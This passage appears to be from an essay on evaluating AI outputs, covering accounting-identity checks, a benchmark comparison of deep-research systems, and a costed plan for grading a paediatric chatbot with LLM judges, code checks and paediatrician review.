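A court ruling can settle whether a contract clause is enforceable in a particular jurisdiction, at least until a higher court or the legislature changes the law, but not whether earlier advice was good. A lawyer who called the clause risky may have been right to do so even if the court later upheld it. Most questions never reach a court, and the disputes that do are probably closer calls than average, so an evaluation based on rulings would overrepresent difficult cases. It would also still rely on expert judgment, that of judges who decided the questions for another purpose.

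Accounting identities are the closest thing to ground truth that doesn't require human judgment. Assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and the parts of a total must add up to it. Code can check both in every spreadsheet with almost no effort, as GAUGE does with balance sheets. Such a check would have caught an error in one of the expert rubrics that Lee and colleagues examined. The parts of Tesla's automotive revenue for the fourth quarter of 2024 didn't add up to the total, and an analyst found that one figure came from the third quarter.

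Checking an accounting identity can only expose inconsistencies, so a spreadsheet that takes all its figures from the wrong year may still add up. Code can also compare the figures with the company's filing, once someone has specified the right filing and line. Whether the growth forecast is reasonable remains a matter of judgment.

Checks of this kind are necessary even when a judge grades the full report. Li and colleagues scored systems separately on long reports and on questions with verifiable answers. OpenAI's o3 deep research had the best score for English reports, 71.8 out of 100, but answered 15 of 40 verifiable questions correctly. MiroThinker answered 21 correctly but scored 53.2 for its reports, so a developer who compared the two by report score alone would have chosen the one that got more of the verifiable questions wrong.

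### A division of labour for one application

Suppose a company wants to test a chatbot that answers parents' questions about sick children, using 500 questions. The work could be divided like this:

| Step | Who does it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | Medical director, with both paediatricians | Decide which symptoms need emergency care and which errors fail an answer outright |
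| Choose questions | Developer and paediatrician A | The developer samples real questions, and A adds emergencies |
| Draft rubrics | Two models from different companies | One drafts criteria from current guidelines, and the other checks every dose and age limit against them |
| Approve rubrics | Paediatrician A | Corrects the drafts before seeing any of the chatbot's answers, and revises them after seeing a few |
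| Check fixed facts | Code | Compares each dose with the permitted range for the child's weight |
| Grade | Three LLM judges, none from the chatbot's model family | Apply the rubrics to all 500 answers |
| Review flagged answers | Paediatrician A | Grades answers on which the judges split over an error that would fail the answer, or that code has flagged |
| Label a random sample | Paediatrician B | Grades 200 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts, and records how serious each fault is |
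| Measure disagreement | Paediatrician A | Independently grades 50 of the same 200 answers |
| Resolve disagreements | Medical director | Corrects lapses, and either chooses between defensible views or accepts both |
| Calculate the pass rate | Developer | Uses B's labels to correct the judges' scores |
| Decide on release | Medical director and head of product | Weigh the pass rate and the serious faults, and answer for the decision |

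Paediatrician B labels the random sample because A approved the rubrics. If A also labelled the sample, the judges might match the labels only because both reflected A's habits.

Suppose A takes six minutes to approve each rubric, a third of the 18 minutes that clinicians needed to write and validate one in the study of patient encounters. Approving all 500 then takes 50 hours. If the judges and the code flag 75 answers and each grade takes 10 minutes, grading the flagged answers and the random sample, including the repeated grades, takes about another 54 hours. At $150 an hour, the first version costs about $15,600 and each later version about $8,100. Having three physicians grade everything would cost $37,500. These figures leave out the time to set the standard, write the emergencies and resolve disagreements.

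Most of the uncertainty is about whether six minutes of review is enough. Nagl considers it an open question whether expert review can make generated rubrics as good as expert ones at an acceptable cost. A tired paediatrician could approve a plausible draft with the wrong age limit, and the judges would then apply the mistake to every answer. To test for this, the developer can plant wrong doses and age limits in some of the drafts. If A misses them, the reviews need more time, or A should go back to writing the criteria where mistakes are most dangerous from scratch.
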